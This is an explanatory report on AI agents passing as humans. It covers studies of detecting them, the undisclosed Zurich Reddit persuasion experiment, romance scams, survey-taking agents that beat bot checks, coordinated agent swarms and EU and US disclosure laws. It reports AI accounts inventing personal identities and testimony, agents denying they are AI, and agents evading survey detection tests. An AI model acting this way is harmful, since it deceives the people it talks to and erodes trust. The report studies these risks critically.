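The philosopher Daniel Dennett expected far worse. In "The Problem With Counterfeit People" (*The Atlantic*, May 2023), he called machines that pass for people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", capable of destroying economies and human freedom. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the central passage, in which he demands laws against creating counterfeit people and passing them on.

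Dennett compared AI agents that pass as people to counterfeit money, which does its damage by undermining the trust that makes money useful. He thought that people can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person with beliefs and desires, so whoever controls such machines can capture people's attention and exploit their fears. Since democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, a population distracted and misled by counterfeit people could no longer govern itself.

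Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* examines whether Dennett's argument is simply an analogy with counterfeit money. On that reading, society punishes counterfeiting because it undermines social trust, and counterfeit people resemble counterfeit money, so society should punish those who make them. The article concludes that putting the analogy at the centre doesn't do justice to Dennett. His argument about freedom can stand without it.

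The analogy with counterfeit money is still useful because it shows how fakes harm people who never meet one. Once shopkeepers know that forged notes are in circulation, they hesitate over real ones too. But a forged note is worthless to anyone who knows it is forged, whereas a correct answer to a tax question is still correct if a machine wrote it. How much an AI agent posing as a human harms someone therefore depends on what they wanted from a human.

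The argument about freedom doesn't depend entirely on failed detection. An AI agent can flatter and frighten people even when it is openly identified as a machine, and human propagandists did the same long before language models. Concealment adds to the danger because it hides who is behind a message and what they want.

Jones and Bergen borrow Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" and suggest a slower harm. People might spend more and more time with imitations of social contact, which could displace real relationships and make them seem less valuable. Their experiments provide evidence that machines can pass as people, but they lasted only minutes, so they can't show whether this harm occurs.

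### What else trust rests on

Much online trust has never depended on conversation with a stranger. Donath (2008), in *Why be nice?*, describes reputation as a community's collective information about a person, which lets people benefit from others' experience and gives everyone more to lose by behaving badly. A buyer who trusts a seller with 4,000 good reviews relies on that record, on the chance of a refund, and on the seller's wish to keep trading. The buyer can rely on all three without knowing whether a person or an AI agent wrote the seller's messages.

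Social networks can support trust in a similar way. Donath (2007) argues that a profile's links to other members imply that those members have vetted its claims. This works only if people are careful about whom they link to, and even then users can invent friends. Somebody may therefore learn to fake reputation and vouching too, but that takes more than fluent text.

How far the third premise is true depends on what somebody wants from the exchange.

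In April 2026 an Airbnb guest who was trying to settle a price difference on a rebooking also asked the host for a French toast recipe. The reply gave one for "a big group breakfast", mentioned the property's two kitchens and went back to the price. TechSpot's *Your Airbnb host might actually be AI* reports that an AI had answered on the hosts' behalf and that Airbnb confirmed the host and listing were genuine. The guest mainly needed to know whether the answer about the price was right and who would honour it. A human employee with no authority to promise a refund would have been no more use than the AI. Whether a person or an AI answered matters more when the answer draws on experience. If a shopper asks whether a pair of boots leaks, a reply that claims to come from somebody who wore them all winter is worth much less if it was written by a machine that has never worn them.

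Readers of a political thread can look up what a bill says, and an argument about it is as good or bad whoever makes it. But people also read threads to find out what others think and what has happened to them. They may take thirty comments against a new hospital charge as evidence that thirty people oppose it, and a nurse's comment as an account of what a nurse has seen. Both inferences fail if machines wrote the comments. Political accounts are often pseudonymous, so readers have little reputation to judge them by. Knowing that the writers are human wouldn't be enough either, since a campaign could be paying them. In Donath's Usenet example, a reader judging praise for a piece of software wants to know whether the writer has tested it or is selling it.

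**A new romantic contact.** Someone looking for a partner is, in large part, looking for a human, because a machine can't meet them or share a life with them. A new contact rarely has a public reputation to consult, and most of what they reveal is hard to check. The third premise is therefore strongest here. The volunteers who exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week sent most of theirs to the AI agent, so attentive conversation can win people over even when it comes from a machine.

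Research on emotional support helps explain why people can value the same words less when they come from a machine. *PeerPen* (2026) asked people about using AI to write replies in online mental health communities. One participant called having an AI write a comment addressed to them "a violation of trust", and another said they would take such a comment less seriously. They weren't worried that the replies would be badly written. A supportive message shows that somebody cared enough to write it, and it loses this meaning if nobody did.

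Similarly, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people treat a message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character when it is labelled AI-assisted. In Donath's terms, the sender's effort was the costly part of the signal.

The argument is therefore strongest for private relationships between strangers and for personal testimony, and much weaker for shops and services that customers can hold responsible.

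### Real people taken for machines

Becoming more suspicious also harms honest people. Donath gives the example of testing the men in "Powerlifter" T-shirts by challenging them to a fight, which goes badly for the challenger if the man really is a powerlifter. Asking a new acquaintance to prove that they are human is less dangerous, but it may offend them or end the conversation. Where most users are people, general suspicion will mostly affect people.

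The best-known experiments on this come from Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*. Participants read short profiles of Airbnb hosts and rated how far they would trust each host, from 0 to 100. Real hosts had written every profile. In the first experiment, half of the participants believed that hosts had written the profiles, and half believed that an AI system had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6.

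The result changed when participants believed that some profiles were written by AI and others by humans. In the second experiment, the more strongly participants suspected that an AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. In part of the third, trust averaged 78.3 for hosts whose profiles seemed "definitely human-written" and 61.7 for those whose profiles seemed "definitely AI-generated". Jakesch and colleagues call this distrust the "Replicant Effect", after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

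That gap of 16.6 points probably overstates the effect of suspicion, because people may also suspect profiles that they already dislike. The third experiment allows a better estimate. The researchers first picked 15 profiles that other people had found human-like and 15 that they had found AI-like, then randomly varied what participants believed about the whole set. Their regression results imply these average ratings:

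| What participants believed | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
| AI wrote some of them | 71.5 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| AI wrote some, and participants judged which before rating each host | 69.4 | 66.2 | 67.8 |

When participants believed that AI had written some of the host profiles and humans the rest, they trusted the AI-like profiles about 3 points less relative to the human-like ones, or 5 points less if they had to judge the origin of each profile first. Merely learning that the profiles were mixed didn't lower average trust, but shifted some of it from hosts with AI-like profiles to hosts with human-like ones. Average trust was lower among participants who had to judge each profile, which might mean that constant vigilance makes people less trusting in general, but a difference of this size could easily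 be due to chance.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) examined who attracts this suspicion. Across three experiments, 940 participants judged press releases attributed to invented freelancers. Humans had written all the texts, but the researchers made half of them sound more like AI by adding wordy phrases and replacing common words with rarer ones.

| Comparison | Suspected of using AI |
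|---|---|
| Men / women | 42.2% / 35.3% |
| White / Black freelancers | 40.2% / 37.2% |
| East Asian / White American freelancers | 42.0% / 35.1% |

The difference between men and women was statistically significant, but the difference between Black and White freelancers was not. The result for East Asian freelancers is uncertain because it was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for writing style.

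Participants' willingness to hire dropped from around 75 out of 100 when they saw no sign of AI to about 40 when they were most suspicious. Some of this drop may again reflect poor writing arousing suspicion, rather than suspicion making participants less willing to hire. Kadoma and colleagues found no clear sign that the same degree of suspicion hurt one group more than another. Even if suspicion caused the whole 35-point drop, a group that people suspected 7 percentage points more often would lose only about 2.5 points on average. An individual whom an employer wrongly suspects could lose far more.

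A person's writing style may matter more than their group in whether others suspect them of being an AI. Jakesch and colleagues' participants largely agreed on which profiles looked artificial, so the same writers may be suspected repeatedly. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, found that readers who weren't told whether a language model was involved often became suspicious, even when people had written the whole text. It warns that certain words can come to be seen as signs of AI writing and that a false accusation can damage a researcher's career. In political arguments, people are also more likely to suspect those they disagree with.

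### Whether trust has fallen

Readers can keep trusting what they read even when much of it is AI-written, if they don't suspect it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed each of 214 people one original post from before 2020 and three that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the small model Gemma 3 had rewritten. Participants rated how trustworthy and transparent the posts were before anyone mentioned AI. Rewriting had no detectable effect on either rating.

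Participants then judged whether a person had written each post without AI, and were right 49 per cent of the time, which Joos and colleagues describe as close to chance. This figure is a poor measure of their ability to detect AI, because three-quarters of the posts were AI-altered and participants tended to assume a human author when unsure. That assumption also explains why their trust held up.

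In one case, failed detection made readers' trust less warranted without reducing it. The most elaborate prompt told the model to add an idea that the original post didn't contain. Readers rated these posts as more trustworthy and more transparent, although the model had supplied the idea and the author had never checked it.

Book reviews offer some evidence of how often readers bring up AI unprompted. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers in February and March 2026, then used a language model to find those in which the reviewer suspected AI authorship. Only 4.4 per cent of the reviews expressed this suspicion. The share was 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI, but that category had just 37 critical reviews. The share was below 6 per cent in every other category, including gardening, at 5.7 per cent.

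Some reviewers had specific evidence, such as pasted chatbot replies or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Dibia measured suspicion and did not establish who had written the books, so nobody knows how many accusations were correct. The overall ratings hardly reflected these suspicions. Half of the critical reviews of the most suspected book mentioned AI authorship, yet it still had 4.1 stars.

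These reviews are a single snapshot of the most visible complaints, so they can't show whether trust has fallen. Other evidence does show changes over time, but only in how people respond to particular signals. Employers on Freelancer.com stopped paying extra for tailored letters, and players of an online listening game mistook real voices for AI more often in 2026 than in 2021, though the recordings had changed too. Neither result measures whether people trust others online less in general. Measuring that would require asking comparable people the same questions over several years and recording what they did, such as whether they answered strangers or bought from new sellers.

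A fall in trust might have little to do with people's actual encounters with machines. In the experiments on Twitter profiles, participants thought bots were more common after seeing a set of profiles that was half bots. Yan and colleagues warn that drawing attention to the threat could feed a culture of distrust. Some people may also lower their expectations without leaving. When the researchers asked participants to rank responses to bots, 14.5 per cent gave first place to accepting manipulation as the "new normal".

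## What changes when agents are numerous

An operator who can run one convincing AI agent can run a thousand for little more than the extra computing bill. Suppose a swindler earns an average of $3 per friendly chat because one stranger in 1,000 sends $3,000. A thousand agents that each start 50 conversations a day would reach 50,000 strangers, find 50 victims and take $150,000. At 20 cents a conversation, the agents would cost $10,000, leaving a profit of $140,000 a day.

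Low costs also make vigilance less effective. If people became so careful that only one in 10,000 paid, the agents would still make a profit of $5,000 a day. Reporting an agent can do more than refusing to pay it. Suppose one person in 100 reports the agent and the platform closes the account at once, so that the operator has to replace 500 accounts a day. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers often buy identities for their profiles, at $70 to $100 each. At $70, replacements would cost $35,000 a day and turn the $5,000 profit into a $30,000 loss. Even rare detection can therefore stop a fraud if new accounts are expensive, although this one would still be profitable at the original success rate.

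Apart from the price of an identity, these figures are all assumptions. The shakiest is that 50,000 new strangers a day will answer.

Agents can also keep up a relationship for months without tiring, and agents with one operator can share what they learn and time their posts to support each other. On a public forum, they can look like many independent people. Suppose a reader thinks each independent comment in favour of a claim doubles the odds that it is true. Ten comments would then multiply the odds by 1,024. If one operator's agents wrote all ten, the comments should together only double the odds. Recognising two of the ten as machines hardly helps, because the reader would still multiply the odds by 256 for the other eight.

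### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The team's anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says the researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. For personalised replies, a language model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. A model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the third kind. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the best. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

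Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent and replies in the forum's own style 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments. Personalising replies by guessing who the poster was therefore made no clear difference.

The comparison with people is less reliable. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans or AI, and few people draft 16 replies and choose the best. They also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because somebody later deleted them. If unimpressed posters deleted their posts more often, the success rates are too high. A delta also records only what a poster conceded at the time. Still, the generic replies did better than about 98 per cent of the forum's regular commenters, so these problems would have to be large to explain the whole gap.

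According to the team, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Nobody asked users, though, so some may have had doubts they didn't voice. Reddit's software may have detected more than users did. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* states that spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the owners.

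Reddit later let the moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts and found that 43 per cent claimed a personal identity or experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. A machine has none of these experiences, so the testimony was false even when the argument was sound.

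The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never appeared together. The experiment therefore shows what many separate deceptions can achieve, but not whether agents can persuade people by seeming to agree with each other.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. But they argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. A university body at first agreed that the risks were minimal and the insights important, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

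Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. In the prompt for guessing users' characteristics, the researchers also told the model, falsely, that the users had given informed consent. They eventually decided not to publish.

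The main disagreement is whether answering the question required deceiving people who had not consented to any research. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That avoids experimenting on users, but it can't show how an unsuspecting person responds in a live debate. Yan et al. and Gressel et al. offer a better alternative, since they deceived volunteers who had consented to a study and told them the truth afterwards. But the volunteers were not in their own community, so some realism was lost.

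Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't debating bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Nobody appears to have measured how the disclosure affected members' trust.

### Romance scams

The volunteers who spent a week messaging a person and an AI agent also gave the agent higher trust scores. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fraudulent investment platform. The agent persuaded about ten of the 22 volunteers (46 per cent), and the human partner about four (18 per cent). With so few volunteers, luck could account for part of that difference. The apps also differed, since the agent recommended a productivity app and the person a puzzle app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training,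 so experienced scammers might have done better.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff found targets and built trust through scripted text conversations, work that agents could plausibly do. All 34 insiders interviewed after mid-2024 said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies, and in a few trials one worker used it to chat with several targets at once.

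No insider interviewed described a scam that ran without people, and the usual explanation was that trafficked labour still cost less than a model. Those interviews ended in 2025, and falling model prices could change that. Even if agents did the early chatting, the operation would still need the 39 or so people who do other work, including the senior staff who take over to extract money. If agents bring in ten times as many promising targets, those staff may not be able to handle them all.

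### Machines that answer surveys

A poll counts every answer, so a fraudulent respondent can affect the result without an audience. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini that completes surveys by itself. It adopts a persona, remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing errors. The agent made only 10 mistakes in 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17.

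Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election. A lead of one percentage point in a poll of 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 invented supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood didn't send the agent into those polls, though, and an attacker would also have to create accounts that the polling company accepts and then invites to the right survey.

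*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between passing one survey and remaining in a panel, a pool of respondents whose accounts and devices a company tracks over time. One author works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, but the distinction is sound.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) invited experts to build agents that could pass as human in their survey. (A different team ran the Turing-like tests for language and vision.) Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey all failed. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, escaped detection every time, but it cost $6.23 per survey to earn a $1 payment.

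That cost should deter people who fill in surveys for money, but not necessarily someone who wants to influence a poll. Seventeen responses would cost about $106. The attacker would find it harder to get the accounts into the panel and learn which tests to expect.

### Swarms in simulations and in the wild

An "AI swarm" is a group of agents that pursue a common goal while appearing to be unrelated people. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) warned that such groups could steer a population's beliefs. Their evidence comes from a simulation in which 200 language models, with opinions taken from real Reddit users, stood in for people. The researchers added 80 agents that argued against the majority for 50 rounds.

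| Topic | Position the agents argued for | Support without agents | Support with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. Some of the effect remained after the agents left if they had stayed long enough. In another simulation, with one agent among 50 simulated people, opposition rose from 10.4 per cent when nobody saw the agent's posts to 42.9 per cent when everybody did. One agent whose posts everybody saw therefore had more effect than 80 agents had on abortion in the larger group.

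These results show that the mechanism can work among language models. People may be more stubborn, leave the discussion, or trust friends over strangers, so the threshold of 40 agents and the percentages are not forecasts of how people would behave.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that four accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, produced 131,399 comments, or 32.4 per cent of the total, though they made up only 0.02 per cent of users. The paper concludes that one person controlled all four, because they commented on posts one after another in rapid succession. Each account's comments were more varied than a typical user's, so a moderator looking for near-identical messages could have missed the coordination.

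The case shows that one operator can produce a large share of a site's content, but not that the comments changed anyone's beliefs. Almost all of the comments were on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and the site was for AI agents.

### Getting anyone to listen

Influence campaigns aimed at people have had mixed success. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026). By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know its purpose. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under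 those names. Their AI-written social media comments, however, seem to have attracted little attention. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier reports of campaigns that used language models to write comments and invent personas but failed to gain traction.

This suggests that an operation's influence can be limited more by how many people it reaches than by how human it sounds. A comment may sound human and still go unread, while a forged document can spread if journalists or politicians repeat it. But OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and a more successful one might still be running.

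Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction when they compare the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, so they count the cost of both steps. A comment that persuades 5 per cent of its 20 readers changes one mind, while an article that persuades one in 1,000 of its 100,000 readers changes 100.

Reach also helps explain why the Zurich accounts did so well. On r/changemyview, posters ask strangers to challenge their views and are likely to read the replies, so an agent starts with an attentive reader. An agent that sends unsolicited messages lacks this advantage. But if enough coordinated accounts make a post look popular, recommendation systems could show it to more people.

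### What a hundred weak judges could do

Large numbers could also help the people trying to detect machines. The participants who had unknowingly worked with AI teammates had a d′ of only 0.117. Suppose 100 such judges assessed the same witness and averaged their impressions of how machine-like it seemed. The average difference between machines and humans would still be 0.117, but if the judges' errors were independent, the spread of the averaged impressions would shrink to a tenth. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of judges:

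d′ of the group = √100 × 0.117 = 1.17

With an unbiased criterion and equal numbers of machines and people, accuracy would rise from 52 per cent for one judge to 72 per cent for the group. If each judge only voted "human" or "machine", the group's d′ would fall to about 0.93, because votes don't record how strong each judge's impression was.

The calculation fails if people make the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between any two judges' errors and n is the number of judges, the formula becomes:

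d′ of the group = d′ of one judge × √(n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r])

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 3.70 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit, and beyond 100 judges extra people add almost nothing. Some correlation is likely because people use similar cues. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, for example, participants wrongly took a conversational style as a sign of a human. Averaging many judges cancels their individual quirks but not a belief they all share. Each agent in that experiment had at most two judges, so we can't tell from the data how well a group of 100 would do.

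Pooling judges' votes lowers accuracy when judges are wrong more often than right. Judges picked the real person over GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt only 27 per cent of the time. If 11 such judges voted independently on each pair, the majority would be right about 5 per cent of the time.

A group therefore needs judges who look at different evidence and vote before seeing anyone else's answer. One judge could check an account's history while another asks an awkward question. Adding people's reports to automated detectors follows the same principle, though it improved accuracy only slightly on the research network DartPost.

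### Why nobody agrees on the number of machines

Online surveys show how much estimates of machine use can vary even within one kind of activity.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* | Prolific participants who copied or pasted on a page with an open question | 45% |
| Survey cited by Westwood | Prolific participants who said they had used AI for open questions | 34% |
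| Zhang and colleagues | Responses that failed at least one of five AI tests, on seven platforms | 6–41% |

The rates in the top two rows include people who got help from a chatbot or merely pasted their own text, so those rates don't necessarily reflect AI agents. Zhang and colleagues looked specifically for agents, but their results depended heavily on the platform. The failure rate was 6 per cent on Prolific and 41 per cent on a service that recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

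Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found still fewer. It flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objected that the company had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't check the tool. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests they more likely came from old scripted bots than from language models.

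A detector's errors can change an estimate considerably. To get from the share of flagged responses to the share of machines, a researcher has to correct for both kinds of error:

share of machines = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 2.4 per cent of people who took the survey in person failed at least one test. If the tests detect every agent, the estimated share of agents is 3.7 per cent on Prolific and 40 per cent on Mechanical Turk. If they detect only two-thirds, as they did when a person helped the agent ChatGPT Atlas, the estimates rise to about 6 and 60 per cent. But if 6 per cent of honest people fail the tests at home, perhaps because they paste text or look things up, the estimate for Prolific falls to zero. None of these estimates includes agents that always pass the tests.

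Estimates for social media have the same problems, and researchers must also choose what to count. On Moltbook, the four accounts were 0.02 per cent of users but wrote almost a third of the comments. A small share of automated accounts on an ordinary platform could also produce a large share of its posts. Neither the share of accounts nor the share of posts measures how many of the posts people see are by machines, which also depends on what the platform recommends and whom people follow.

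## Rules that require AI to identify itself

The simplest argument for disclosure rules is that people can't reliably detect AI agents, so whoever runs an agent, and therefore knows what it is, should tell them. A company can do this in one sentence, whereas a customer could question the agent for fifteen minutes and still get it wrong. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) rest on similar reasoning. They add that people who know they are dealing with AI can decide how far to rely on it.

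People's inability to tell an AI from a human doesn't by itself create a duty to disclose. Diners can't taste which of two cooks made their soup, and nobody expects the restaurant to tell them. A duty makes sense only if the answer matters to people, as it does to someone looking for a partner but hardly to someone asking when a shop closes. An operator can't know in advance what each person wants, so telling everyone is easier than working out who needs to know. For example, a guest who starts by asking an Airbnb host about the price may go on to ask whether the beach is worth the walk, and then it matters more whether a person is answering.

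### What European law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current text. The article's first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into use under their own name. People must get the information clearly, and no later than their first interaction.

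The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but not the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The only grace period under Article 50, for marking AI-made content, ended on 2 December 2026.

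Much of the detail comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A chatbot can introduce itself as an AI in its first message, and a voice assistant can do so aloud. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or conversations with an AI companion. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks. Yan and colleagues' agents, which jokingly denied being AI, would have broken this rule if a company had offered them to the public.

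The Act does not apply to AI systems that exist solely for scientific research. One example the Commission gives is a study of whether people can tell AI systems from humans in spoken conversation. The exclusion does not change researchers' ethical obligations, so it would not have settled the dispute over the University of Zurich's Reddit accounts. Police may also use undercover AI agents where the law authorises it.

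Some agents deal with strangers on a user's behalf, for example by making bookings or answering letters. The European Commission wants these agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't predict when an agent will interact with a person, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Office supervises only some systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €2 million risks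 at most €60,000.

### Narrower rules in the United States

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead somebody in California about its artificial identity only if the person using the bot intends to knowingly deceive them about the content of the messages in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable.

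Many of the undisclosed encounters described so far would fall outside this law. The Zurich accounts sold nothing and weren't trying to influence an election. An AI that answers for an Airbnb host and quotes the right price may conceal that it is an AI, but it doesn't deceive anyone about the content of its messages. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

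California has a separate law for companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into believing it is human. If operators know a user is a minor, they must always say that the chatbot is AI and repeat the reminder at least every three hours. The law doesn't cover bots used only for customer service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

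The *Maine Revised Statutes* (Maine Legislature, 2025) require businesses to notify consumers clearly whenever a chatbot may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human.

| Law | What it covers | When it requires disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI systems that interact directly with people | Unless the use of AI is obvious or a law enforcement exception applies |
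| California's bot law | Bots used online to encourage a sale or influence an election | When the user intends to mislead people about the bot's identity and deceive them about the content |
| California's companion law | Companion chatbots | When a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors |
| Maine's chatbot law | Chatbots in trade and commerce | When a reasonable consumer may be misled |

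Since 5 November 2025, New York's AI companion law has required operators to disclose that no human is involved, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. The law firm ZwillGen lists New York among six states whose laws require a reminder every three hours for all users, not only minors. Two of the six, Connecticut and Washington, also require operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human. Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

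Several state companion bot laws also prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals, according to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*. A notice saying "I am an AI" would not prevent this deception, since a user could still believe that the AI had a clinical licence.

The federal government opposes the state laws. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* describes a December 2025 executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with federal policy. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that the state's AI Transparency Act was "an unfixable bill". JD Supra also describes wiretap lawsuits against companies that use chatbots. These concern recording conversations without consent, so a company could lose one even if it had disclosed that its chatbot was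 an AI.

### When the use of AI is obvious

The EU's exception applies if the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Most participants in the detection experiments would probably fit that description, yet they often mistook an agent for a person. If obviousness depended on how an agent writes, hardly any agent with a good persona prompt would qualify for the exception.

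The European Commission's interpretation of the exception fits these results. It limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience, and it expects the provider to demonstrate this. It adds that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one. Its examples of obvious AI include coding assistants available only to professional developers, internal tools for trained staff, and characters in a single-player video game. In each case people know from the setting that no human is answering, so they don't have to work it out from the conversation.

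A provider who wanted to prove by experiment that its AI is obviously an AI would have to test people who hadn't been warned that one was involved. Most of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers took their AI partner for a human until they learned that one partner was an AI, and then picked it out. A company that tested only people who had been warned could claim that its AI was obvious even if it fooled people who hadn't been.

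Someone would still have to decide how many people must recognise the AI. If a company's callers did as well as the participants in Barrington, Bohacek and Farid's live video calls, 195,000 out of every million would not have recognised the AI after ten seconds.

California's companion law and Maine's law don't require disclosure by default. California's requires it if a reasonable person "would" be misled, and Maine's if a reasonable person "may" be misled, which is easier to satisfy. Agents like those of Yan and colleagues, which fooled about half of the people who met them, clearly may mislead a consumer. Whether a reasonable person "would" be misled is less clear, and a court might have to decide. An operator can avoid the question by disclosing the AI.

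### Telling people and marking text

Telling a person "you are talking to an AI" identifies who is answering, while marking a text as AI-made identifies where the words came from. Either can apply without the other. A human clerk might send a customer a paragraph written by ChatGPT, or an AI agent might paste in a refund policy drafted by a lawyer.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. People usually can't see such a mark, so the European Commission doesn't accept it as a way to tell them they are talking to an AI. The Commission lists some exceptions to the marking duty, including source code and very short strings of characters, and the duty doesn't apply to AI that only helps with standard editing.

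Article 50(4) requires deployers to add labels that people can see or hear. Deployers are those who use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. They must label deep fakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-made text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A newspaper can leave out the label if somebody has reviewed the article's substance, including its facts and not just its spelling, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility.

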